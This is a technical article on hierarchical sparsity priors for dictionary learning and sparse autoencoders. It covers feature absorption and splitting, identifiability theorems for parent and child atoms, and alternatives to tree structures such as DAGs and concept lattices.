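# Tree-structured and group sparsity priors for dictionaries of hierarchical features

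## Sparse dictionaries, parent and child features, and why parents go missing

Sparse dictionary learning takes many signals, such as image patches or neural network activations, and searches for a set of directions such that a weighted sum of only a few of them comes close to any given signal. The set is the *dictionary*, and each direction is an *atom*. The weights for one signal are its *code*, and the *support* of the code is the set of atoms with nonzero weight. Neuroscientists have used the idea since the 1990s to model how the brain encodes images. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models to find which concepts their activations contain.

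A *prior*, in the broad sense used here, is any penalty, constraint, probability model or training rule that favours some codes or dictionaries over others. Plain sparsity is a flat prior, meaning that it penalises each atom in use and ignores how the atoms relate to each other. Tree-structured and group sparsity priors add such relations, usually the rule that a narrow atom may appear only together with a broader one. People want these priors because flat sparsity tends to damage or lose the broad features when the features in the data form a hierarchy.

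### The sparse autoencoder

For language models, the standard formulation comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They write an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a fixed offset, the d's are atoms of length one, and the z's are the code. The fixed length matters, because otherwise one could make every atom enormous and every coefficient tiny without changing the sum. There are usually more atoms than x has dimensions. The motive for that is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and relying on few of them being active at once. With so many atoms, infinitely many codes produce the same x, and only the demand for a short code narrows the choice.

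Finding the best sparse code exactly is computationally intractable in general. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates it using a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = W_d z + b_d, and the columns of W_d are the atoms. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak method partly because it scales (they trained on 8 billion activation vectors) and partly because they worried that a stronger solver might find features that the network being studied cannot read.

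Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² under some sparsity rule. The original rule, L1, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. An L0 rule charges for the number of nonzero coefficients instead. That number jumps rather than changing smoothly, so a design called JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold and trains on a smoothed version of the count. TopK has no penalty at all: it keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, spreads the same budget over a batch of inputs, so that some inputs get more atoms than others. (Papers also write "L0" for the average number of active atoms per input.)

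### Two ways to lose a parent

An atom *fires* on an input when its coefficient there is nonzero, and the inputs on which a feature is active form its *firing set*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call a feature the *child* of another, its *parent*, if the child is never active without the parent. The child's firing set therefore lies inside the parent's. Children of the same parent are *siblings*. For example, "comma" and "question mark" are both children of "punctuation mark".

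In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found an example in features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their dictionary with 512 atoms had one base64 feature. With 4,096 atoms it had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ASCII text. With 16,384 atoms there were many more. The features did not form a strict tree, because they could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

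*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how splitting affects punctuation features. The large dictionary has atoms for commas, question marks and periods, but none for punctuation marks in general. The punctuation direction remains only as a component of each narrow atom.

*Feature absorption* is the partial version, and it is harder to notice. The dictionary keeps an atom that looks like "punctuation mark" and fires on most punctuation but not on commas, because the comma atom now includes the punctuation direction and represents both features by itself. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), had already described an atom that fired only on apostrophes but not on all of them. Absorption may have caused this, though splitting could look the same.

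### The arithmetic

Suppose 100 inputs contain a punctuation mark, of which 60 are commas and 40 are marks for which the network has no narrower feature. Let p be the punctuation direction and c the direction that commas add. The two directions are at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. A comma produces the vector p + c, and any other mark produces p.

| Inputs | Separate atoms p and c | Parent atom p and merged atom p + c |
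|---|---|---|
| 40 other marks | 40 coefficients | 40 coefficients |
| 60 commas | 120 coefficients | 60 coefficients |
| Total | 160 | 100 |

Both dictionaries have two atoms and reproduce all 100 vectors exactly, so the choice between them depends only on the sparsity rule. That rule favors the dictionary in which "punctuation mark" means "punctuation mark other than a comma".

These totals assume an L0 penalty. Under L1 with unit-length atoms, the gap shrinks a little, because p + c has length √2, so each comma needs a coefficient of about 1.41 and the merged dictionary's total penalty is about 125. That is still lower than the separate dictionary's, and it would be lower at any other fixed strengths of p and c, because the length of a sum of two vectors is less than the sum of their lengths unless they point the same way. TopK also favors the merged dictionary, but through the reconstruction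 error. With k = 1, the separate dictionary has to drop either p or c on every comma, while the merged one reconstructs everything.

The pressure to merge is stronger if the remaining 40 inputs are all question marks with their own direction q. Separate atoms for p, c and q need 200 coefficients, while the merged atoms p + c and p + q need only 100 and leave the third atom free for an unrelated use. Absorption has then become splitting, because no input contains the parent without one of its children.

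Chanin and colleagues prove the L1 case using a parameter δ that runs from 0 to 1. The child's atom is c + δp and the parent's coefficient on commas is 1 − δ, so reconstruction is perfect for every δ. In the example above, the L1 penalty is 160 − 60δ, which falls as δ increases. Their proof lets the merged atom grow longer than 1, but with unit-length atoms the penalty also falls over the whole range, from 160 to 125. The L0 count, by contrast, stays at 160 for every δ below 1, because the parent still fires on commas. It drops to 100 only at δ = 1, when the parent stops firing on them.

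So under an L1 penalty, training moves away from the faithful dictionary even if it starts there. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the general condition that, at an optimum of an L1-penalised dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active. This rules out child features, which by definition turn on only while their parent is active.

Trained SAEs match the arithmetic's predictions, at least in toy settings. Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of inputs and three in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one rare feature occur only alongside the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The rare feature's atom became the sum of the two features' directions, and the common feature's atom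 stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present. The SAE recovered the other two features as cleanly as before. A BatchTopK SAE trained on slightly larger toy data showed the same pattern.

This result depends partly on the assumption of fixed strengths. A single merged atom has a fixed ratio of p to c, so it cannot match a parent whose strength varies. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's atom turned back on as a small correction, with a coefficient of 0.22 where the true value was 1. They call this partial absorption. It also occurred, more mildly, in an imperfect hierarchy where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time and the coefficient fell to 0.67.

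### First letters in language models

It is hard to prove that a parent is missing in a real network because nobody has a list of the true features. Chanin and colleagues got around this by using spelling, since we can check whether a word starts with S. The word "short" always does, so "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is one of its children.

They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a single direction, on the activations at the new word. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the same model with roughly 16,000 or 65,000 atoms each, for the atom that best matched each probe. In every SAE, the matching atoms did not classify first letters as well as the probes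 did.

For example, in an SAE at layer 3, atom 6510 looks like a good detector of "starts with S", with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Atom 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the S direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of "S". When the researchers switched atom 1085 off, the model's preference for the answer S fell far more than when they switched off any other atom. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from atom 1085 before repeating the test. This is better evidence than cosine similarity alone, because it shows that the model was using the S component inside the word's atom.

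To count such cases, they took words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main letter atoms were inactive. A word counted as absorbed if the atom with the largest causal effect on the answer also pointed at least slightly along the probe (cosine above 0.025) and its effect was clearly larger than the runner-up's. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested showed absorption by this measure, including smaller sets they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider dictionaries and sparser codes had more of it. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it misses cases where the parent fires weakly or several atoms absorb it together. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to another position in the text.

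### What later work made of it

The letter test became a standard benchmark. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended it to all layers and to partial absorption, and ran it with other tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption got worse in every design as the number of atoms rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, but only slightly with nested training, which forces the first few atoms to reconstruct the input without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced nested training, report an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, at 40 active atoms per input.

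First letters are a narrow basis for a general claim because they provide only 26 parents, all concerning spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both hard absorption, where the parent stops firing, and soft absorption, where the parent weakens as the child grows stronger, in SAEs trained on images. Both systematically damaged the hierarchies. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense, for the case where a family's shared direction becomes a more efficient description than its separate children, and computes the sparsity penalty at which this happens.

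Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when concepts are hierarchical, absorption patterns are partial minima. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement, so training can get stuck there. They also construct SAEs with essentially zero reconstruction error whose atoms match none of the true features. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true features.

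Dorrell thinks it is probably a mistake to conclude from splitting that networks store narrow concepts and no broad ones, since the objective splits hierarchies whether or not the network has them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports some supporting evidence from a method that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. Raising that method's capacity left the number of components in use flat, at 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders (relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input) used more atoms roughly in proportion to the number available. The flat count does not establish that the parents survived, but it does suggest that endless splitting is a property of activation-based dictionaries.

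Chanin and colleagues name group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding among the possible remedies. A rule that forbids the comma atom unless the punctuation atom is also active would exclude the 100-coefficient dictionary. It would not exclude settings of the dial between 0 and 1, where the parent still fires and the comma atom still contains some of the parent's direction. The activations in the arithmetic example fit every setting of the dial equally well. The spelling experiments identified the parent using outside information: labels for the letters and the model's answers after an intervention. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It is similarly unclear whether a hierarchical prior recovers a structure that is there or chooses one of many equally good descriptions.

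## What the data can determine when a child never appears without its parent

The more of a dictionary the data determine on their own, the less is left for a hierarchical prior to determine. The relevant parts are the firing sets, the path subspaces, the directions of the individual atoms, and the hierarchy, meaning which feature sits under which. The *path subspace* of a feature is the span of its atom and its ancestors' atoms; for "comma" it is the plane containing the punctuation direction p and the comma direction c. A part is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines it under stated assumptions, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the atoms. The firing sets, the path subspaces and the hierarchy are identifiable under fairly strong assumptions. But if a child never appears without its parent, assumptions about firing patterns alone cannot make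 the direction of the child's atom identifiable.

### The parent–child exchange

Let a_p and a_c be the atoms of a parent and its child, and let z_p and z_c be their coefficients on some input. Then for any number t,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + t z_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − t a_p).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because t z_c a_p appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The exchange subtracts t a_p from the child's atom and compensates by adding t z_c to the parent's coefficient. The same t works on every input, so a_c − t a_p is an ordinary atom of a new dictionary. (If atoms must have length one, the new atom can be divided by its length and its coefficient multiplied by the same number.) The δ in the comma example is −t.

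The reconstruction stays the same on every input. Where the child is inactive, z_c is zero and nothing changes. Where the child is active, it stays active, and the parent's new coefficient, z_p + t z_c, is nonzero unless the two terms cancel. Without such cancellation, the supports also stay the same. The tree constraint depends only on the supports, so the new codes satisfy it if the old ones did. Therefore, neither this constraint nor a penalty that counts active atoms can determine t.

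All this depends on the hierarchy being strict. If the child fired without the parent on some input, the exchange would switch the parent on there, with coefficient t z_c. The code for that input would then use one more atom, which we can detect with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

The exchange changes the child's atom and the parent's coefficients but leaves the parent's atom and the child's coefficients the same up to scale, so the data can fix the latter two. Chemists, who often split a table of measurements into the spectra of several substances and the amounts of each over time, use the term "fractional uniqueness" when the data fix one of a substance's two profiles but not necessarily the other. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives the term alongside full and partial uniqueness.

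In a deeper tree, a multiple of each ancestor can be added to an atom. A root with two children and four grandchildren has seven atoms and ten free parameters, one for each child and two for each grandchild. A feature in the middle is both a parent and a child, so its atom and its coefficients can both change. No combination of these changes alters the path subspaces, because each atom changes only by multiples of its own ancestors.

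This freedom matters to anyone who interprets atoms by their geometry. If a comma direction c and a question-mark direction q are at right angles to each other and to p, subtracting t units of p from both gives two atoms with cosine similarity t²/(1 + t²). This is 0 at t = 0, 0.5 at t = 1 and 0.9 at t = 3, yet the data are the same in all three cases. Similar directions among sibling atoms may therefore reflect the choice of t rather than any closeness between the concepts.

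Interventions on the model could in principle distinguish between dictionaries that fit the data equally well, since adding a_c to an activation changes it differently from adding a_c − t a_p. The evidence so far is limited. *HiPACE* reports that moving activations along a family's direction changes the model's scores for the parent category, but parent and child directions had comparable effects. The experiment therefore links the effect to the family's subspace but does not identify a single parent atom.

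Psychometrics has a discrete version of the exchange. A "Q-matrix" lists which skills each test question requires. If everyone who can multiply can also add, then listing addition as well for a question that requires multiplication doesn't change who meets its requirements. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) groups matrices that differ only in such redundant entries into an equivalence class, and defines "densifying" and "sparsifying" operations that produce the matrices in the class with the most and the fewest requirements. Without a hierarchy among the skills, each class contains only one matrix.

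### Which exchanges nonnegative coefficients allow

An SAE with a ReLU encoder produces no negative coefficients, and this rules out some values of t. Positive values are always allowed, since they only raise the parent's coefficient. Negative values lower it, and the input where the parent is weakest relative to the child sets the limit. Suppose the data contain three commas, with comma strength 1 and punctuation strengths 0.5, 1 and 2:

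| t | Comma atom | Parent's coefficients on the three commas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a_c − a_p | 1.5, 2, 3 |
| 0 | a_c | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| −0.4 | a_c + 0.4 a_p | 0.1, 0.6, 1.6 |
| −0.5 | a_c + 0.5 a_p | 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| −1 | a_c + a_p | −0.5, 0, 1 (not allowed) |

In general, let r be the smallest value of z_p/z_c over the inputs where the child is active. Any t above −r leaves all the supports unchanged. At t = −r the parent stops firing on at least one of these inputs, and absorption begins. In the first toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, every strength was 1, so r was 1 and the parent stopped firing on all of the child's inputs at once.

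The same limit appears in *nonnegative matrix factorization*, which is dictionary learning with nonnegative atoms and coefficients. Gillis and Rajkó restate an old theorem that if the factorization is unique, no component's support contains another's. They prove it by the exchange with a small negative t, which always works on a finite sample because the smallest of finitely many positive ratios is positive.

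With unlimited data, r can fall to zero. Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, therefore state the necessary condition as a ratio. For any two components and any k > 0, however small, some input must have the first component weaker than k times the second. They call such data "boundary close". A hierarchy can satisfy this condition if the parent is sometimes very faint while the child is strong, and then no negative t remains.

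Positive t is harder to exclude. Nonnegative matrix factorization can exclude it when subtracting the parent's direction would make some entry of the child's atom negative. SAE atoms may have negative entries, so SAEs have no such upper limit on t.

Inputs with a comma lie in a wedge between a_p and a_c, and raising t opens the wedge wider than is needed to contain the data. A rule that always picks the narrowest wedge would find a_c if the parent's strength sometimes drops to almost nothing. If the parent is always at least half as strong as the child, the rule returns a_c + 0.5 a_p, which is a partly absorbed atom. Whether the rule is right therefore depends on how weak the parent can get relative to the child, which cannot be determined from the wedge.

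The dictionary may not be unique even when no firing set contains another. Laurberg and colleagues give a counterexample with three inputs, each combining a different pair of three atoms. A dictionary with a separate atom for each input describes the same data.

### What the classical theorems require

Uniqueness theorems exist for flat sparse codes, and their proofs show where a hierarchy causes problems. They start from the *spark condition*, which requires that two different codes with at most k active atoms never produce the same vector or, equivalently, that any 2k atoms of the dictionary are linearly independent. If the dictionary is known, this condition makes the code unique. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that it also makes the dictionary unique, given enough samples from every possible support of k atoms.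 Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k atoms per input is the original one, reordered and rescaled. An earlier theorem needed the other dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too, but this one does not.

Their argument begins with all the samples that use one particular support. A rival dictionary has only finitely many supports, so with enough samples at least k of them must share a rival support. Those k samples span the whole subspace of the original support, so the rival support must span the same subspace.

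We can then get from subspaces to atoms by taking intersections. If two supports share only atom i, their subspaces intersect only in the line through that atom. The rival dictionary's subspaces must intersect in the same line, so it also has an atom on that line.

The sample sizes in the general theorem are much larger than necessary. With 16 atoms and k = 3, there are 560 supports, and the theorem requires 940,800 samples. If the coefficients are random, four samples per support, or 2,240 in total, suffice with probability one.

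Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that the data need not contain every support. They require instead the *singleton intersection property*, which means that the supports containing any given atom have no other atom in common. For example, if 16 atoms are arranged in a four-by-four grid and only the rows and columns are supports, the data need just eight of the 1,820 possible four-atom supports, and each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. The theorem also requires that each atom belong to the same number of supports, but it weakens the spark condition, which has to hold only on the union of any two supports in the chosen family. The result also holds under noise, with an error in the atoms that grows in proportion to the noise.

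### Where a tree stops the argument

Every support that contains "comma" also contains "punctuation mark", so intersecting these supports leaves both atoms, however much data there is. The corresponding subspaces intersect in a plane, and this argument cannot narrow the direction of "comma" any further. In a larger tree, the same steps lead to the subspace spanned by the atoms on the path from the root to the feature, provided each atom outside the path is missing from at least one support that contains the feature. For a root, the path is the root alone, so its direction can be identifiable even though those of its descendants are not.

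Garfinkle and Hillar prove that their conditions are sufficient but leave open which are necessary. The intersection property is necessary. If every support containing atom i also contains atom j, one can move some of j's direction into or out of i, so the dictionary is not unique.

Restricting the supports makes codes easier to find but atoms harder to identify. Consider one parent with nine children in three-dimensional space, where each input contains the parent and one child. Without the tree rule, two-atom codes cannot be unique, because the spark condition would require any four atoms to be linearly independent, which is impossible in three dimensions. With the rule, only nine pairs remain as supports. Any two of these pairs involve only three atoms, which can be linearly independent, so the codes can be unique.

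The nine planes all contain the parent's line, like pages of a book meeting at the spine. Given the dictionary, one can easily tell which plane an input lies on and read off its code. But because the planes meet only along the parent's line, the data determine that line and each plane while leaving a child's atom free to point in almost any direction within its own plane. Inputs that used two children without the parent would help determine those children's atoms, but the tree constraint forbids such supports.

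Recent papers apply the classical theorems to SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a TopK SAE satisfies the spark condition if it is trained to zero error and its encoder exactly inverts its decoder on sparse codes. Separate training runs should then find the same atoms. In artificial data with 16 atoms in eight dimensions, three of them active at random, TopK matched the true atoms with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Random supports are a favourable case, though, because the argument assumes that the data cover the supports in Hillar and Sommer's theorem, and data from a strict hierarchy lack many of those at any sample size.

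Separate TopK runs on language-model activations agreed at about 0.80. This agreement does not establish that the data determine the directions, because every run can converge to the same value of t if the training rule favours it.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, prove that a form of nested training recovers atoms in order of how often they fire, which would put parents ahead of their children. But the proof assumes the spark condition and relies on the classical uniqueness result, so it rules out reordering the atoms but not the exchange. It is also uncertain whether any of these results apply in practice. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make the codes identifiable, and the usual near-linear encoder appears too weak to find those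 codes even if they do.

### The theorems of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address hierarchies directly in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a language model's representation of each text is exactly a sum of at most K of M true atoms, with nonnegative coefficients. They also assume a quantitative spark condition: for some constant γ > 0, combining the atoms with any coefficients v, at most 2K of them nonzero, gives a vector at least γ times as long as v. Their theorems are machine-checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

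Theorem 1 concerns dictionaries that reproduce every representation exactly. Suppose the true dictionary has M atoms and uses K of them per input. The theorem assumes that the true codes are *rich*, meaning that for each set of K atoms, no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains all the coefficients that occur. Then any exact dictionary with the same M and K must be the true one, up to reordering. No exact dictionary can use fewer than K atoms per input, and one with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K on some input.

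They explain the result with an imagined person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is shorter until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk and needs a second word, such as "nosidewalk", to cancel the part that does not apply, which removes the saving. But a comma is always a punctuation mark, so an atom that merges the two never needs such a correction. Theorem 1 assumes richness, which requires every set of K atoms to occur together, including sets that contain a child without its parent. A strict hierarchy across all possible inputs violates this requirement, so the theorem does not apply.

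Theorem 2 allows the dictionary to be too small and its reconstruction imperfect. It requires a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, and a training distribution with three properties:

- each input activates exactly K true atoms;
- whenever one atom is active, any other given atom is inactive with at least some fixed probability ρ;
- for each support, the strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a density bounded above and below.

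Let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all atoms except the m most common. By the theorem, a dictionary of size m recovers, to any accuracy short of perfect, both the direction and the firing set of every atom whose frequency is at least C·T(m). C depends on the desired accuracy, K and the other constants, but not on m or M.

For K = 32, the formulas in the proof give a C above 10³⁰⁰⁰. No trainable dictionary would satisfy the inequality unless its tail was practically empty, so the theorem describes a limiting case. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is probably loose, and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than it guarantees.

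The second property rules out hierarchies, because a parent is always active when its child is. Theorem 3 replaces it with the assumption that atoms come in families of one parent and two children. Each input activates a fixed number of families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. Each child must have at least a fixed minimum probability, and no family may always accompany another. The strengths again fill the whole range from 0 to 1, but they need not be independent. Under these conditions, a sufficiently large dictionary recovers the firing sets of the parent and both children for every sufficiently common family. The threshold has the same form as before, except that the tail is counted in families.

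### Why the parent comes back, and why its children's directions do not

Theorem 3 is surprising at first, because its parent never appears without one of its children, the case in which merging helped most in the earlier arithmetic. The outcome changes because the theorem assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary separately, and that the dictionary may use as many atoms for each input as the input has true features. Under the second assumption, shorter codes bring no benefit.

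A merged atom can represent only inputs along a line, but when the two strengths vary separately, the inputs fill a two-dimensional region. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best merged atom points along p + c and leaves a squared error of (z_p − z_c)²/2, which averages 1/12, or one eighth of the average squared length of the input. The error was zero in the earlier example because both strengths were always 1.

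So accurate reconstruction requires two atoms in the plane of "punctuation" and "comma", and two in the plane of "punctuation" and "question mark". With only three atoms available, one must lie in both planes. The planes meet only in the line of the parent, "punctuation", so the shared atom must lie on that line.

A dictionary with spare atoms could avoid this by using four atoms, two for each plane, and no single atom would then fire for the whole family. The theorem excludes this by requiring the learned dictionary to satisfy the quantitative spark condition. The two planes together span three dimensions, so four atoms in them are linearly dependent and violate the condition. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this condition. That seems to be the main reason the theorem might not apply in practice, although Peng and colleagues report that lost parents returned in the largest SAEs they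 trained.

The guarantee covers only the firing sets because of the exchange, which Peng and colleagues write down with t ≥ 0. Every positive t rotates the child's atom without changing the firing sets. Any negative t would make some coefficient negative, because their data include inputs where the parent is much weaker than the child.

Their proof establishes slightly more than the theorem states. By intersecting learned supports, they show that one learned atom lies close to the parent's line, and that this atom and another span nearly the same plane as the parent and the child. This line and plane are again the path subspaces, and the proof recovers them approximately even when reconstruction is imperfect.

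The spark condition limits how large t can be, because a very large t makes the child's atom point almost directly opposite the parent's. For a perpendicular pair and γ = 0.5, the upper limit is about 1.13. This still leaves an interval of dictionaries with the same reconstructions and firing sets. An assumption about the strengths, such as statistical independence between parent and child, could identify one of them.

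### From firing sets to a hierarchy

Once the firing sets are known, they determine the hierarchy without further assumptions. One feature is an ancestor of another if its firing set contains the other's and is larger. Containment is transitive, so "punctuation mark" contains whatever "comma" contains, and there can be no loops. If the ancestors of each feature are nested inside one another, the structure is a tree (or several), and a feature's parent is the ancestor with the smallest firing set. If a feature for French questions lies inside both "French" and "question", and neither contains the other, it has two parents and the structure is a directed acyclic graph, which allows multiple parents.

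If two features have identical firing sets, neither is the parent of the other. The exchange then works in both directions, and the data determine only the plane that the two atoms span.

A learned parent atom's firing set can be nearly correct and still miss an entire child. Suppose the atom never fires wrongly and misses 5% of the inputs on which it should fire. Its F1 score is 0.97. But if some child accounts for 5% of the parent's inputs, the misses could be exactly that child's firing set. The parent would then have lost the child to absorption, and the containment that defines the hierarchy would be absent. Theorem 3 avoids this problem by assuming that each child has a minimum share of its family and that the firing sets are accurate enough given that share, but real families have many rare children.

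One feature can also be active on every input where another is, even when the two are conceptually unrelated. A feature that is active on nearly every input will contain many unrelated features in this way. *Tree SAE* (2026) found pairs of SAE atoms with this containment but unrelated meanings. It therefore accepts a pair as parent and child only if the pair also passes a second test, on how the parent helps to reconstruct the child's concept.

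## Choosing the structure: one tree, several parents, or crossing categories

The firing sets determine which features contain which others, but a hierarchical prior needs some structure before those sets are learned. The usual choice is a tree, which suits punctuation marks but not categories that cross each other.

### Four nationalities and five professions

Suppose each input describes a person with one of four nationalities and one of five professions, and all 20 combinations occur. The activation for a French doctor is the sum of a "French" direction and a "doctor" direction, each with its own strength. Nine atoms then reproduce all the data, with two active for each input.

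A tree that describes the same people must put one of the attributes on top. With nationality on top, there are four parents with five children each, such as "French doctor", which makes 24 nodes. With profession on top, there are five parents with four children each, which makes 25. Both trees reproduce every input with two active atoms, as the nine separate atoms do, but they repeat directions to do so. The "doctor" direction appears four times in the first tree, and the "French" direction appears five times in the second.

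| Structure | Atoms | Active per person | Extra atoms for a sixth profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attributes | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree, nationality on top | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Tree, profession on top | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Attributes plus combinations, each with two parents | 29 | 3 | 5 |

The data favour neither tree. The two have equal errors and code lengths, and one has one fewer node only because there are fewer nationalities than professions. The firing sets of "French" and "doctor" overlap, but neither contains the other, so if a parent's firing set must contain its child's, none of the nine attributes has a parent.

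Repeating "doctor" under each nationality leaves less training data for each copy. If 1,000 people are spread evenly over the combinations, a single "doctor" atom can learn from 200 of them, while each of the four copies gets only 50. If the training data contain no Italian doctors, the tree has no atom for them, but separate "Italian" and "doctor" atoms can still represent them. Adding a third attribute with three values brings the number of separate atoms to 12 and the number in a three-level tree to 84.

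The data also determine the atoms better when nationality and profession are separate attributes than when they form a tree. Suppose the nine directions are linearly independent and the strengths vary freely. Each of the 20 combinations then fills part of a plane, and a dictionary with two active atoms must have two atoms in each plane. That makes 40 in total, counting an atom once for each plane it lies in. A nationality atom lies in five planes and a profession atom in four, while any other atom lies in at most one. Nine atoms can therefore reach 40 only if they are the four nationalities and the five professions. In the tree with nationality on top, each of the 20 children allows its own parent–child exchange, so 20 numbers remain free.

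This changes if some combinations never occur. If every samurai in the data is Japanese, "samurai" belongs under "Japanese". If every profession occurred in only one nationality, a tree with nine nodes would describe the data without repeating anything. The missing combinations are the evidence for a hierarchy, but in a small sample a combination can be missing by chance.

### Features with two parents

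Paris is a city and it is French, so "Paris" has two parents and the structure is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). If we force it into a tree, for example by putting "Paris" only under "city", we lose the link to "French". The tree constraint then keeps "city" active on every mention of Paris but doesn't keep "French" active, so the Paris atom can absorb "French".

A DAG can protect both parents, and group penalties with overlapping groups can enforce this, but the penalty's design depends on whether an atom needs all its parents or only one. Paris needs both. Grandien and colleagues, who define concept hierarchies as DAGs to allow several parents, give the example of a racket that could be for tennis or for squash, where one parent is enough. Strictly, the firing set of "racket" is then not contained in either parent's firing set. A second parent also leaves the child's atom less determined,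 because the exchange works with both parents and the path subspace grows from two dimensions to three.

The difference between a tree and a *forest*, a set of trees without a common root, matters much less, because adding a root that is active on every input turns any forest into a tree. The fixed offset b of a sparse autoencoder already serves as such a root.

Multiple parents are not rare. In WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words to more general ones, some nouns have several parents, so the database is a DAG. To get a tree of its nouns, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, chose the parents that put each noun as far as possible from the root. This probably did little harm to their study, since the average co-occurrence of two words fell with their distance in much the same way before and after the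 conversion. But the rule is a convention, and another would have given some nouns different parents.

Learned dictionaries show the same pattern. Noa Nabeshima, one of the developers of nested training, trained dictionaries of increasing size on a small language model and linked an atom to one in the next larger dictionary when their activations were similar enough on the inputs where the larger dictionary's atom fired. The links often formed a DAG. Nabeshima simplified the diagrams to trees by keeping only each atom's strongest parent, but warned that this obscures the true structure. Some atoms may have two parents only because the smaller dictionary contains two near-copies of one concept, which the links alone cannot rule out.

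### Lattices of concepts

*Formal concept analysis* builds a hierarchy from a table of objects and attributes without having to put one attribute on top. A *formal concept* pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the attributes are all those the objects share and the objects are all those that have every one of these attributes. The concepts form a *lattice* when ordered by inclusion of their object sets, so any two have a largest common subconcept and a smallest common superconcept.

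The example with nationalities and professions has 31 formal concepts: everyone, the nine attributes, the 20 combinations, and an empty concept at the bottom. Deleting the professions and the empty concept leaves the tree with nationality on top, while deleting the nationalities instead of the professions leaves the tree with profession on top. The firing sets of the nine attributes determine the whole lattice, so 31 atoms aren't needed to get it.

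Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, apply the method to sparse autoencoders, with inputs as objects and atoms as attributes. To check whether a dictionary can express "French doctor", one finds the atoms that fire on every French doctor, then all the inputs on which those atoms fire together. If those inputs are all French doctors, the dictionary represents the concept without a separate atom for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the lattice records the hierarchy in the learned activations, which may differ from the one people have in mind. For example, if absorption stops the "French" atom from firing on inputs about Paris, the lattice will not put Paris under "French".

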